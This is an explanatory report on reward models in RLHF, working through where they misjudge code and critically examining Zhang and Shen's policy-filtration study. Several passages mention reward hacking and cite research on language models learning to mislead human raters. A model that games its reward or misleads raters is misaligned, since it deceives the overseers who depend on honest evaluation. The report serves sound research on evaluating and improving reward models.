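# Reward model error on responses that humans find hard to evaluate

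## How a reward model learns from human judgements

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements of language-model responses. They then use it in place of people during reinforcement learning, which involves scoring far more text than anyone could pay people to read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy is the language model trained with these scores, and raters are the people whose judgements train or check the reward model.

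During this training, the reward model's scores are the policy's only measure of quality, so the policy can learn the reward model's mistakes. It is therefore important to know where those mistakes occur, especially whether they cluster on responses that raters find hard to judge.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard version of this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. This produced a model that could follow requests, which they used as the starting point for three further steps.

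The first step is to collect comparisons between responses. About 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses per prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

In the second step, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model. They took a starting model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into word probabilities, and trained it to output a single number. Their reward models had 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal weights), while the largest policy had 175 billion. They chose the smaller size because it saved computing power and because they had found that training at the full size could be unstable.

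The third step does not involve the raters. The policy generates responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had earlier used much the same steps on summaries of Reddit posts, with raters choosing the better of two summaries. Developers can repeat these steps with new comparisons of the newer policy's responses, and in production they usually do, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For InstructGPT, however, most of the comparisons were of responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore had to score responses from a policy that was becoming less like the models that produced its training data.

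### The Bradley-Terry formula

A comparison records which response won, and the reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives program A a score of 1.5 and program B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, and a difference of 3 predicts that about 95 in 100 would choose A.

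Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices. For each pair in the data, it computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the reward model to reduce that loss. If the rater chose A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and the scores need little adjustment. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment, which moves the two scores closer together, is nearly three times as large. Over many comparisons of similar pairs, the difference between the scores settles where the predicted share of raters who prefer A matches the observed share. If 90 raters in 100 prefer A, the difference settles at the logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2.

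The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the data therefore do not generally determine a unique reward function. A score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

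The size of the difference between two responses' rewards reflects how reliably raters choose one over the other, which need not match how much better it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that a pairwise comparison may not show how strong a preference is. A large advantage that is hard to notice can therefore add little reward, even when most raters choose the better response. For example, if B has a flaw that would corrupt a customer's records, but it is so well hidden that only 55 raters in 100 choose A, the fitted difference is 0.2. If 90 raters in 100 prefer a response for its tidy comments, the difference is 2.2.

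Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed value, that the rater perceives this value plus some random noise, and that the rater picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the noise is independent across responses and always has the same Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula follows exactly. Such noise does not systematically favour any kind of response, so the assumptions exclude a rater who consistently misses one sort of bug or distrusts one sort of solution. The fitting procedure cannot separate that rater's bias from real value.

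### The penalty for drifting

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. They hold it back, because the score is, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it, at best a proxy for what they want. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average score of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

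KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single response, it is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. If training has made a response ten times as probable and β is 0.1, the objective subtracts 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23 from that response's score. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase reward.

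Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring, when it might otherwise collapse onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's responses from becoming too different from the reward model's training data, where its scores have some support.

The objective has an exact solution, an ideal policy in which the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(score / β). Nobody can compute this policy in practice, because that would mean listing every possible response, but the formula shows how a scoring error changes the policy. Suppose two responses were equally likely under the starting model and deserve the same score, but the reward model scores one correctly and the other 0.5 too low. With β at 0.25, the ideal policy produces the underscored response about one-seventh as often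 as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 1/150 as often. The penalty therefore reduces the effect of scoring errors, but it reduces the effect of correct score differences in the same proportion.

### True quality, verdict and score

A response has a true quality, a rating that a particular person gives it under particular conditions, and a score from the reward model. It is easy to confuse these three when discussing reward models.

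Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction formally in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and measure part of the gap. In their programming experiment, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write their own test cases and run the code. The researchers measured true quality separately, counting a program as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. The students' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time on programs from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

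The gold label is the independent verdict on a response, here the result of the full set of tests. It is the best available proxy for true quality, and it counts as gold because it doesn't depend on the raters' judgements. A response is hard to evaluate when raters working under stated conditions often disagree with its gold label. The definition includes the conditions because a student with ten minutes may misjudge a program that an engineer with a day could judge easily.

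A reward model's score can be wrong for two reasons. The rater may misjudge the response, or the reward model, which generalises from a limited number of comparisons, may score a response differently from how raters would have judged it. These errors can cancel out when the reward model fails to learn a mistake that its raters made.

### Measuring error, and naming its kinds

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Guessing yields 50%. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing who decided which response was better. Ouyang and colleagues used the raters' own preferences. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the raters left out and 72.4% accurate on those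 in the training set. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice did.

A reward model's agreement with its human raters doesn't measure how often it is right. A reward model that reproduced every mistake of its raters would reach 100% agreement, but if those raters had picked the worse response in 30% of pairs, it would reach only 70% against gold labels. An average can also hide where the errors are. An 80% average, for example, could come from 95% accuracy on three-quarters of the pairs and 35%, which is worse than chance, on the remaining quarter.

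Random error can favour either response, so it averages out over many judgements. Suppose 100 raters compare a correct program with a faulty one, and each independently has a 30% chance of choosing the faulty one by mistake. About 70 choose the correct program, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores it 0.85 higher. The mistakes narrow the gap between the scores, but the correct program still ranks first, and more raters would make that ranking more certain.

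Systematic error shifts judgements in a consistent direction. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a faulty program to a correct one because it looks cleaner. The fitted reward model then scores the faulty program 0.85 higher, and adding a thousand raters with the same bias would leave that gap about the same.

Data from Wen and colleagues hint that raters' mistakes in code are more often shared than independent. The raters' verdicts correlated with the gold label at 0.49 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) and with each other at 0.63. If their mistakes had been independent, two raters would have correlated at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Correctness alone can't explain this much agreement, so the raters were probably responding to the same features of a program, some of them misleading. Their testing habits may be one cause, since raters in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests, 2.4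 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. With ten raters, this evidence is suggestive at best.

Errors also differ in direction. Undervaluation means scoring a response too low relative to its gold label, and overvaluation means scoring it too high. Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to a correct program that uses the standard method, −0.3 to a correct program that uses a rare method, and 0.4 to a program that fails its tests. Pairwise accuracy counts one error, because the faulty program scores higher than the correct program that uses the rare method, but it does not show which of the two scores is wrong. Comparing the two correct programs helps, because they have the same gold label. The one that uses the rare method scores 1.5 lower, which suggests undervaluation. In training, undervaluation steers the policy away from good responses, while overvaluation rewards bad ones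 and can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in quality.

### Why code suits the question

All of this requires a gold label that is independent of the raters, and most text has none. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked on improving summaries, defined a good summary by their own judgement, and they agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If a reward model and a rater disagree about a summary, only another reader can settle the matter. One way round this is a simulated set-up due to Gao and colleagues, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human feedback. Labels then cost almost nothing, but they come from a model, so such an experiment cannot show what people get wrong.

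Running a program shows whether its output matches what the problem demands, and the result does not depend on how readable or strange the code looks to a person. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, chose code generation and mathematics for their experiments because the quality of a response there "can be precisely measured". For one of their benchmarks, they collected 160 problems from programming contests and attached 100 test cases to each. Tests can miss faults and do not measure whether a colleague could maintain the code, but they make it possible to compare a response's true quality with the human verdict and the reward model's score.

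Code is a slightly odd place to study reward model error because, where tests exist, developers can train the policy directly on the test results. Lambert calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is now used alongside RLHF to train leading models. Reward models are mostly used where no such check is available. Code can show how a reward model errs when someone can check its judgements, but applying the finding to essays, advice or research plans requires further argument.

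## The claim and the study it comes from

The claim that reward models do worst on the responses people find hardest to judge comes from an appendix to Zhang and Shen's 2024 paper, *Policy Filtration in RLHF to Fine-Tune LLM for Code Generation*. The paper is mainly about how to train better policies with reward models known to be inaccurate. An expanded version with five more authors appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

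Zhang and Shen noticed that their reward model seemed more trustworthy when it gave a response a high or low score than a middling one. They therefore changed the reinforcement-learning step so that the policy learned less from responses with middling scores, and the change raised scores on programming benchmarks.

In the appendix, they explain why they expect the same pattern in other tasks. They argue that some responses are easy to evaluate because they match a known correct answer or contain an obvious error, while others are harder, such as a response that tries a novel approach. They conclude that responses people find hard to evaluate "should also be hard instances for the reward model".

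To connect this conclusion with their observation, they must also assume that the reward model tends to give middling scores to the responses it judges inaccurately, though they don't state this assumption. The full argument is that human difficulty in evaluating responses leads to reward model error, which in turn leads to middling scores. The experiments address only how scores relate to correctness. Zhang and Shen introduce the rest with the word "intuitively", and in a lay summary for the conference, Zhang and colleagues describe the work as mostly empirical and leave the theory for later.

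### Two readings of the claim

A response can be hard for a reward model in two senses, and either can hold without the other. The reward model may rank hard responses wrongly more often than easy ones (the accuracy reading), or it may score hard responses too low (the undervaluation reading).

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2 to correct programs that use a familiar method and 0 to faulty ones. It then scores programs that use a rare method, half of them correct. If it cannot tell the correct ones from the faulty ones, it might give them all a score of 1. Its ranking of the rare programs would be no better than guessing, as the accuracy reading predicts. But it would score the correct ones 1 point too low and the faulty ones 1 point too high, so the errors would cancel out and it would have no overall bias against the rare method.

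Now suppose the reward model gives −0.5 to the correct rare programs and −2.5 to the faulty ones. Its pairwise accuracy among rare programs is 100%, because every correct one scores above every faulty one. But each rare program scores 2.5 lower than a familiar program of the same quality, and a correct rare program scores below a faulty familiar one. The undervaluation reading predicts this error, and a test that compared rare programs only with each other would not detect it.

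The appendix supports only the accuracy reading, because calling a response a hard instance does not indicate whether the reward model scores it too high or too low. The undervaluation reading probably appeals to readers because of the example of a novel approach. If the reward model cannot judge unfamiliar solutions, it is easy to infer that it scores them too low. But a response can be hard to evaluate without being novel. For example, a program may use a familiar method and contain a well-hidden bug, in which case the reward model is more likely to overvalue it than undervalue it.

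### The reliability plot

The observation behind the study comes from a plot of reward against correctness. Zhang and Shen took HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests, and had a fine-tuned policy write 10 responses to each problem (1,640 in total). Their reward model, which they trained with the standard recipe, scored every response. They grouped responses with similar rewards and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. Each group is one point on the plot, and the points form a line. Zhang and Shen repeated the procedure ten times, which produced ten lines.

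Where the ten lines lie close together, responses with similar rewards had a similar pass rate every time. Zhang and Shen call the reward model reliable there, for example at rewards above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The lines spread apart in the middle of the scale. Zhang and Shen found the same pattern on four more benchmarks: MBPP (378 short Python problems), their own set of LeetCode contest problems, and two sets of mathematics problems, Ape210K and CMATH.

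Two statistical objections to this reading of the plot follow from the procedure Zhang and Shen describe, though they do not discuss them. Neither objection comes from a published critique.

One is that the lines would spread apart in the middle even if the reward model had no weakness there. Imagine a perfectly calibrated scorer, meaning that of all the responses it scores at 0.7, exactly 70% are correct in the long run, and likewise for every other score. Suppose each group holds 80 responses, about what 1,640 responses would give if divided among 20 groups. The share of correct programs in a group still varies by chance from one repeat to the next, with a standard error of

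√(p × (1 − p) / 80)

where p is the long-run share. At 50% correct the standard error is 0.056, and at 95% it is 0.024. Over ten repeats, the highest and lowest lines would typically be about 17 percentage points apart where half the programs are correct, and only 7 or 8 points apart where 95% are. If fewer responses received middling scores, the groups there would be smaller and the lines would spread further still.

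The plot could still contain evidence of a real weakness. If the lines in the middle spread by much more than 17 points, or if the pass rate there had no consistent relation to the reward, chance alone would not explain the result. Zhang and Shen do not compare their lines with this baseline, and a perfectly calibrated scorer would also produce the pattern they report.

A middling score from such a scorer means that about half of the responses with that score are correct. The score accurately reflects uncertainty, and a policy learns little from it. That may be a good reason to leave those responses out of training, but it doesn't show that the reward model makes mistakes on them, let alone that people would make the same ones.

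The other objection is that the analysis pools different problems. Scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, so a reward of 0.2 could belong to the best response to one problem and the worst response to another. When Zhang and Shen group responses by reward across all 164 problems, a middling group may mix good answers to problems with generally low scores and bad answers to problems with generally high scores. The reward model might therefore rank the responses to each problem correctly and still look unreliable in the middle of the plot. Its rewards track pass rates fairly well across problems, so the scales cannot differ wildly, but the plot does not show how much of the apparent unreliability comes from pooling and how much from real misjudgement.

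### How the filter works

Zhang and Shen used this observation to modify proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and called the new version Policy Filtration for PPO (PF-PPO). The policy generates several responses to each prompt, five in their experiments, and the reward model ranks them by score. A filter then selects responses at random according to fixed weights, and the policy learns only from those. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

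The study tested three filters. Best-of-N keeps only the top-scored response. Best-random takes the top-scored response half the time and one of the others otherwise. Best-worst takes either the top-scored or the bottom-scored response, with equal probability. With five responses, the weights are as follows:

| Filter | Top-scored response | Each of the middle three | Bottom-scored response |
|---|---|---|---|
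| None | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Best-of-N | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-random | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Best-worst | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Only best-worst removes the middle while keeping both ends. Best-random draws three-eighths of its training responses from the middle three ranks, compared with three-fifths when there is no filter. The filters also select responses by rank within a prompt, while the plot concerns the size of the reward. If all five responses to an easy problem score above 0.8, best-worst keeps the lowest of them as its "worst", even though Zhang and Shen consider rewards in that region reliable.

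To choose among filters before paying for a full training run, Zhang and Shen used R-squared, a standard measure of how well a straight line predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

An R-squared of 1 means the line predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average every time. The researchers again grouped responses with similar rewards and treated each group's average reward and pass rate as one data point. For responses from the fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning, R-squared was 0.886 without a filter, 0.952 with best-worst and 0.454 with best-of-N. They took the rise to 0.952 as a sign that best-worst had selected responses whose rewards were more reliable.

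R-squared would change in this way even if every reward were equally reliable. This objection also comes from arithmetic, not from the study. The denominator of R-squared measures how widely the actual pass rates vary. Keeping only the top and the bottom makes them vary more, which raises R-squared, while keeping only the top makes them vary less, which lowers it. The perfectly calibrated scorer shows this effect clearly if its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each group holds 80 responses.

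| Responses kept | R² for the imaginary calibrated scorer | R² reported by Zhang and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.886 |
| Top and bottom (a fifth each for the imaginary scorer) | 0.99 | 0.952 |
| Top only (a fifth for the imaginary scorer) | 0.75 | 0.454 |

The imaginary scorer's values follow the same order as the reported ones, even though the scorer is equally well calibrated in the middle and at the ends. Averaging over groups also makes R-squared much higher than it would be for single responses. For individual programs, which either pass or fail, the same scorer's R-squared is only 0.33 over all responses and 0.65 over the top and bottom fifths.

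Zhang and Shen report two values for best-random with the same fine-tuned policy, 0.922 in one table and 0.841 in another, and do not explain the difference. The unfiltered value is 0.886, so best-random improves on having no filter only if 0.922 is correct. If 0.841 is correct, best-random makes the rewards less reliable by their own measure, even though it gives the best HumanEval result of all the methods they tried.

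The table with the lower figure also lists two unfiltered versions of PPO, at 0.782 and 0.886. According to Zhang and Shen, the two versions differ in how many responses they collect for each prompt. The two figures are 0.104 apart, which is more than the 0.066 improvement from best-worst filtering.

Zhang and Shen say that R-squared generally correlates with final performance but caution that it is not a perfect guide. Over the 11 training methods in that table, the correlation between R-squared and the HumanEval score is 0.80. Without best-of-N, which has both the lowest R-squared and the lowest score, the correlation drops to 0.47. R-squared may help a developer avoid a bad filter, but it is weak evidence about where a reward model errs.

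### What the filter achieved

The main experiments used DeepSeek-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. Zhang and Shen compared filtered and unfiltered training on HumanEval, MBPP and the LeetCode contest problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that each trained policy solved with a single answer.

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
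| Fine-tuning only | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, five responses, no filter | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The fairest baseline is PPO with five responses and no filter, because it differs from PF-PPO mainly in the filtering. PF-PPO with the best-random filter scores higher than this baseline by 2.7 points on HumanEval, 0.9 on MBPP and 3.2 on LeetCode. It also uses less computing power, since it updates the policy on about two of every five responses.

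The abstract gives larger gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0% on the three benchmarks. These match relative increases over other methods. On HumanEval, for example, the score of 82.9 is 7.9% higher than the 76.8 scored by Magicoder, an earlier model of similar size. On LeetCode, the score of 33.0 is 3 points, or 10%, higher than the 30.0 reached by BOND, a method that repeatedly trains the policy to imitate its own best-scored responses.

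These are small differences on small benchmarks. A gain of 3.2 points on 160 LeetCode problems is about five problems, and the standard error of a pass rate near 30% with that many problems is 3.6 points. All the methods attempt the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem would be more precise, but Zhang and Shen do not report such a comparison. They also took each method's best score from five passes through the training data, which favours methods whose results fluctuate more.

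The best-worst result on LeetCode fits Zhang and Shen's explanation least well. They report that the reward model is less accurate on these problems and say this makes middling rewards less reliable. Removing middling responses should therefore help most here. But best-worst, which removes all of them, beats unfiltered training by only 0.6 points, while best-random, which keeps some, gains 3.2. Something other than removing middling responses seems to account for at least part of the improvement.

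With best-of-N, the policy learned only from top-scored responses, and the results were barely better than fine-tuning alone. Zhang and Shen conclude that reinforcement learning also needs bad responses, so that the policy can learn from the contrast. This suggests that the mixture of good and bad responses a filter produces can affect training whether or not the rewards in the middle are unreliable.

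Their mathematics experiments, which used Qwen1.5-7B, another open model, come closer to separating the two effects. They compared several sources of reward, including an ordinary reward model trained on preferences and an oracle. The oracle is a program that extracts the final answer from a response and checks it against the true answer. It can err if it extracts the wrong text, but it doesn't give middling scores of doubtful reliability. If filtering worked only by removing unreliable rewards, it should do almost nothing for a policy trained with the oracle.

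But filtering with best-random raised the oracle-trained policy's accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% on Ape210K and from 90.8% to 91.2% on CMATH. With the ordinary reward model, the gains were larger, from 84.1% to 86.2% and from 92.3% to 95.1%. Noisy rewards may therefore account for some of the gain, especially on CMATH. On Ape210K, most of the gain remained with the oracle, whose rewards had hardly any noise.

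The published version adds a much larger test, which compares PF-PPO with standard PPO when one policy is trained on many kinds of task. A model called Doubao-25k serves as both the policy and the reward model. PF-PPO raised accuracy by 2.3 points on 1,203 logic problems and by 1.1 points on 1,759 mathematics problems. On 3,933 coding problems, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for a single answer and raised it by 0.1 points for the best of five. Both coding changes are below the 0.5 points that Zhang and Shen count as significant.

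Filtering had essentially no effect on this coding set, which is 24 times the size of HumanEval, even though the idea began with coding. The policy was a different model and learned many tasks at once, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier gains. But it makes it hard to treat those gains as evidence that reward models for code generally have a faulty middle region that filtering repairs.

### Four programs for one problem

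Zhang and Shen illustrate the reward model's mistakes with four responses to a LeetCode problem. The task is to write a function that converts a fraction to a decimal string and puts any repeating digits in parentheses. The function should return "0.5" for 1/2 and "0.(6)" for 2/3.

All four programs use long division and record where each remainder first appeared, because the digits start repeating when a remainder recurs. Two programs are correct and two are wrong, and one of each received a high reward. The table shows what three of them return for 1/2, 2/3 and 1/6.

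| Program | Reward | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one step per line | High | 0.5 | 0.(6) | 0.1(6) |
| Correct, dense | Low | 0.5 | 0.(6) | 0.1(6) |
| Wrong, misplaced parenthesis | High | 0.5 | 0(.6) | 0.(16) |

The fourth program is wrong and received a low reward. It cannot handle a decimal that ends without repeating, so it fails on 1/2. Zhang and Shen describe this as an obvious error that the reward model easily detects.

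The fault in the highly scored wrong program is smaller and easier to miss. The program stores the decimal point as the first item in its list of digits but counts positions as though the point were not there, so it puts the opening parenthesis one place too early. For 2/3 it gives "0(.6)". For 1/6 it gives "0.(16)", which looks like a proper answer but stands for 0.161616…, when 1/6 is 0.1666…. Zhang and Shen explain the program as a mixture of two correct approaches, one that stores the point and allows for it when counting and another that adds the point at the end. They say that even GPT-4 could hardly identify the mistake.

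How hard this program is for a person to evaluate depends on how they check it. Someone who only reads the code, or runs it only on 1/2, could easily miss the misplaced parenthesis, but running it on 2/3 reveals the error. The reward model scores the text without running the program, so an error that is hard for it to detect can be easy for a rater to find by running the right test case.

The dense program, by contrast, is correct but receives a low reward. Zhang and Shen attribute this to the code being harder to read, because it combines several operations in one line. For instance, it multiplies the remainder by ten and divides it again in a single statement, while the correct program with a high reward uses separate steps.

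Density is a plausible cause of the lower reward, but the two responses also differ in other ways. The highly scored one opens with seven numbered steps of explanation, several of them a few sentences long, while the dense one has four short steps and puts more of its explanation after the code. The highly scored response also ends with a claim that its code correctly handles a denominator of zero, but the program would crash on 1/0. Zhang and Shen did not rewrite one program in the style of the other while keeping everything else the same, so the example cannot show which difference lowered the dense response's reward.

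Although its lines of code are crowded, the dense program uses the same standard algorithm as the program with the high reward, including the dictionary of remainders. It is an example of undervaluation, and possibly of a response that people would dislike reading, but it isn't evidence that reward models penalize original solutions.

The example also fits poorly with the explanation it accompanies. Zhang and Shen present these four responses to show what high, middling and low rewards look like and why middling rewards are unreliable, but none of the four has a middling reward. Both the reward model's mistakes are at the ends of the scale, where the reliability plot is supposed to show that it can be trusted. A few such mistakes are compatible with a high average accuracy at the ends. But if these two responses were the top and bottom of their set of five, a best-worst filter would keep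 them, and training would push the policy towards the response with the misplaced parenthesis and away from the correct program.

A second comparison in the same appendix is more relevant to novelty. Zhang and Shen asked two trained policies to write a program that finds all the "safe" nodes in a network, those from which every path eventually reaches a dead end. The policy trained with standard PPO used topological sorting, which works backwards from the dead ends with a queue. The policy trained with PF-PPO used depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before trying another. Both programs were correct. From such comparisons, Zhang and Shen conclude that PF-PPO makes a policy more likely to use standard approaches and give shorter, more readable answers.

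This result would occur if the filter removed unusual but correct solutions because they received middling scores, but it would also occur if the reward model simply preferred short, readable code. Topological sorting is itself a textbook method, and this is only one problem, so the comparison suggests that filtering may reduce novelty but gives little evidence for it.

### The missing human judgements

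The study did not measure how hard any response was for a person to evaluate. Zhang and Shen had tests and reward model scores but, unlike Wen and colleagues, no human verdicts to compare them with. They also did not count how many of the responses with middling rewards used novel approaches. Their argument uses a middling reward as a proxy for a response that the reward model cannot judge, and relies on intuition to link such responses to those that people find hard to evaluate.

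Zhang and Shen also report that the reward model was less accurate on LeetCode, but this does not supply the missing evidence. Contest problems are harder for people to solve, but Zhang and Shen say accuracy fell because it is harder for the reward model to tell which of two responses is better, especially when both contain errors. After fine-tuning, the policy solved only 15.2% of these problems, so pairs of faulty programs must have been common. Choosing the less faulty of two failed programs is a different task from recognising an unusual program that works.

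It is also unclear whether people helped train the reward model. To build its training data for HumanEval and MBPP, Zhang and Shen selected 7,000 prompts and had the fine-tuned policy write five responses to each. They kept the pair with the greatest edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other). They did the same with 400 prompts for LeetCode. They do not say who or what decided which response in each pair was better. In the lay summary, Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers train reward models on "a few human annotations", but they are describing the general practice and do not say where these labels came from.

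Who labelled the pairs affects what the study can show. If people did, the reward model could have learned their mistakes on hard programs. If another language model did, the reward model would have learned that model's mistakes, which may not resemble a person's.

Tests could also have supplied the labels, at least for LeetCode. Zhang and Shen built their LeetCode fine-tuning data from the policy's own correct answers, so they must have had a way to check correctness. If the labels came from tests, the reward model's comparisons contained no human judgement, and its errors would come from gaps in the tests or from generalising badly from a few hundred or a few thousand pairs. The misplaced parenthesis could be an example of bad generalisation. Zhang and Shen chose the pair of responses whose text differed most, so the reward model may have seen few pairs in which a tiny change separated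 a correct program from a faulty one.

The claim could still be true of a reward model trained on test results rather than human labels. Subtle bugs are hard for both people and reward models to find by reading a program without running it, so both could misjudge the same responses. Better raters would not improve such a reward model, though they might greatly improve one whose errors came from human labels.

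## What makes a response hard to evaluate

Zhang and Shen's argument begins with a premise about people, which is that raters misjudge some responses far more often than others. They did not test it, and a test needs a definition of difficulty that researchers can measure. The simplest is the share of raters whose verdict on a response differs from its gold label:

difficulty = P(rater's verdict ≠ gold label)

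This number holds only for the stated conditions, including the question raters answer. If the question is whether a program is correct, raters who guess are wrong half the time, so a difficulty near 0.5 means raters cannot tell. A difficulty of 0.9 means most raters reached the wrong verdict, usually because something in the response misled them, and hiring more raters would not correct the mistake.

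When raters compare two responses, each rater's verdict is their choice between the two, and difficulty is the share of raters who choose the worse one. How hard a program is to judge therefore depends on which response it is compared with.

### Five sources of difficulty

Sometimes a comparison is hard because the two responses have nearly equal worth. Both of these functions add up a list of numbers:

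```python
def total(xs):
    return sum(xs)

def total(xs):
    result = 0
    for x in xs:
        result += x
    return result
```

When two functions are both plainly correct, each is easy to judge by itself, but a rater has little reason to prefer either. The gold label from tests is a tie. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) leaves tied pairs out of its benchmark of code comparisons because they are inherently ambiguous. Mistakes on these pairs do little harm, because a policy loses almost nothing by learning to prefer the wrong function.

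A defect that appears only on rare inputs is more serious. One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. This program looks like a solution:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(v for v in l1 if v in l2)
```

The program gives the right answer on both examples in the problem's description. But if the first list contains a repeated value, the output repeats it too. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the program returns [1, 1] when it should return [1]. The gold label is clear if the tests include a list with repeats.

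A rater may also not know the method that a program uses. The next function receives a list in which every number appears twice except one, and has to find the exception:

```python
def single(nums):
    x = 0
    for n in nums:
        x ^= n
    return x
```

The `^` operator combines two numbers bit by bit. A number combined with itself gives 0, and the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so every pair cancels out and only the unpaired number remains. Someone who doesn't know this can't see from the code why it works. Some raters are unfamiliar with the method, although it is a standard trick in programming contests.

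Correct code can be hard to read even when the rater knows the method. This function tests for leap years:

```python
def leap(y):
    return not y % (4 if y % 100 else 400)
```

The expression applies the usual leap year rule, that a year must be divisible by 4, or by 400 if it is a century year. To see this, a reader has to work through a condition inside a remainder inside a negation.

The remaining source of difficulty is taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, showed programmers two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers. One version explained almost every step:

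```python
# Base case: if n is 1, return 0
elif n == 1:
    return 0
```

The two responses contained the same instructions, but one was heavily commented and the other had few comments. Of the three experts who rated this pair, one strongly preferred the heavily commented version and two preferred the one with few comments.

Mokhova and colleagues collected preference ratings for 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that differed in commenting, modularity, readability or computational complexity. Each pair received ratings from three of the 73 experts on a six-point scale with no neutral option. Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 points on questions about commenting. Ratings picked at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. The researchers didn't set a gold standard for individual pairs because they regarded the preferences as subjective.

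| Source of difficulty | Is there a gold label? | What could settle the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal worth | Yes, but it is a tie or close to one | A finer measurement, such as speed |
| Defect on rare inputs | Yes | A test with the right input |
| Unfamiliar method | Yes | Tests, or an explanation of the method |
| Hard to read | Yes | Tests, or a clearer rewrite |
| Taste | No | Nothing independent of raters' opinions |

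These sources lead to different errors. Raters overvalue a program when they miss a hidden defect, and undervalue correct code when they distrust it because they can't follow it. Raters can disagree on a matter of taste without anyone being wrong, so the definition of difficulty does not apply there.

### Hard problems with easy answers to check

A hard problem can have an answer that is easy to evaluate. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. An easy problem can also have an answer that is hard to evaluate. Finding the shared elements of two lists is an exercise for beginners, but an experienced programmer could miss the fault in the solution above.

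Hard problems also get many responses that are easy to reject. A program that crashes on the first example in a contest problem takes seconds to judge, however difficult the problem is. A benchmark on which models rarely succeed may therefore contain few responses that raters would misjudge. Responses to harder problems could still tend to be harder to evaluate, but this would need to be measured.

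### When the measures of difficulty disagree

Rater error against a gold label is the measure of difficulty that fits the definition. Without a gold label, researchers can instead measure how much raters disagree, how long they take, or how confident they say they are. Researchers can check these substitutes in experiments with code, and each can give the wrong idea of which responses are harder to evaluate.

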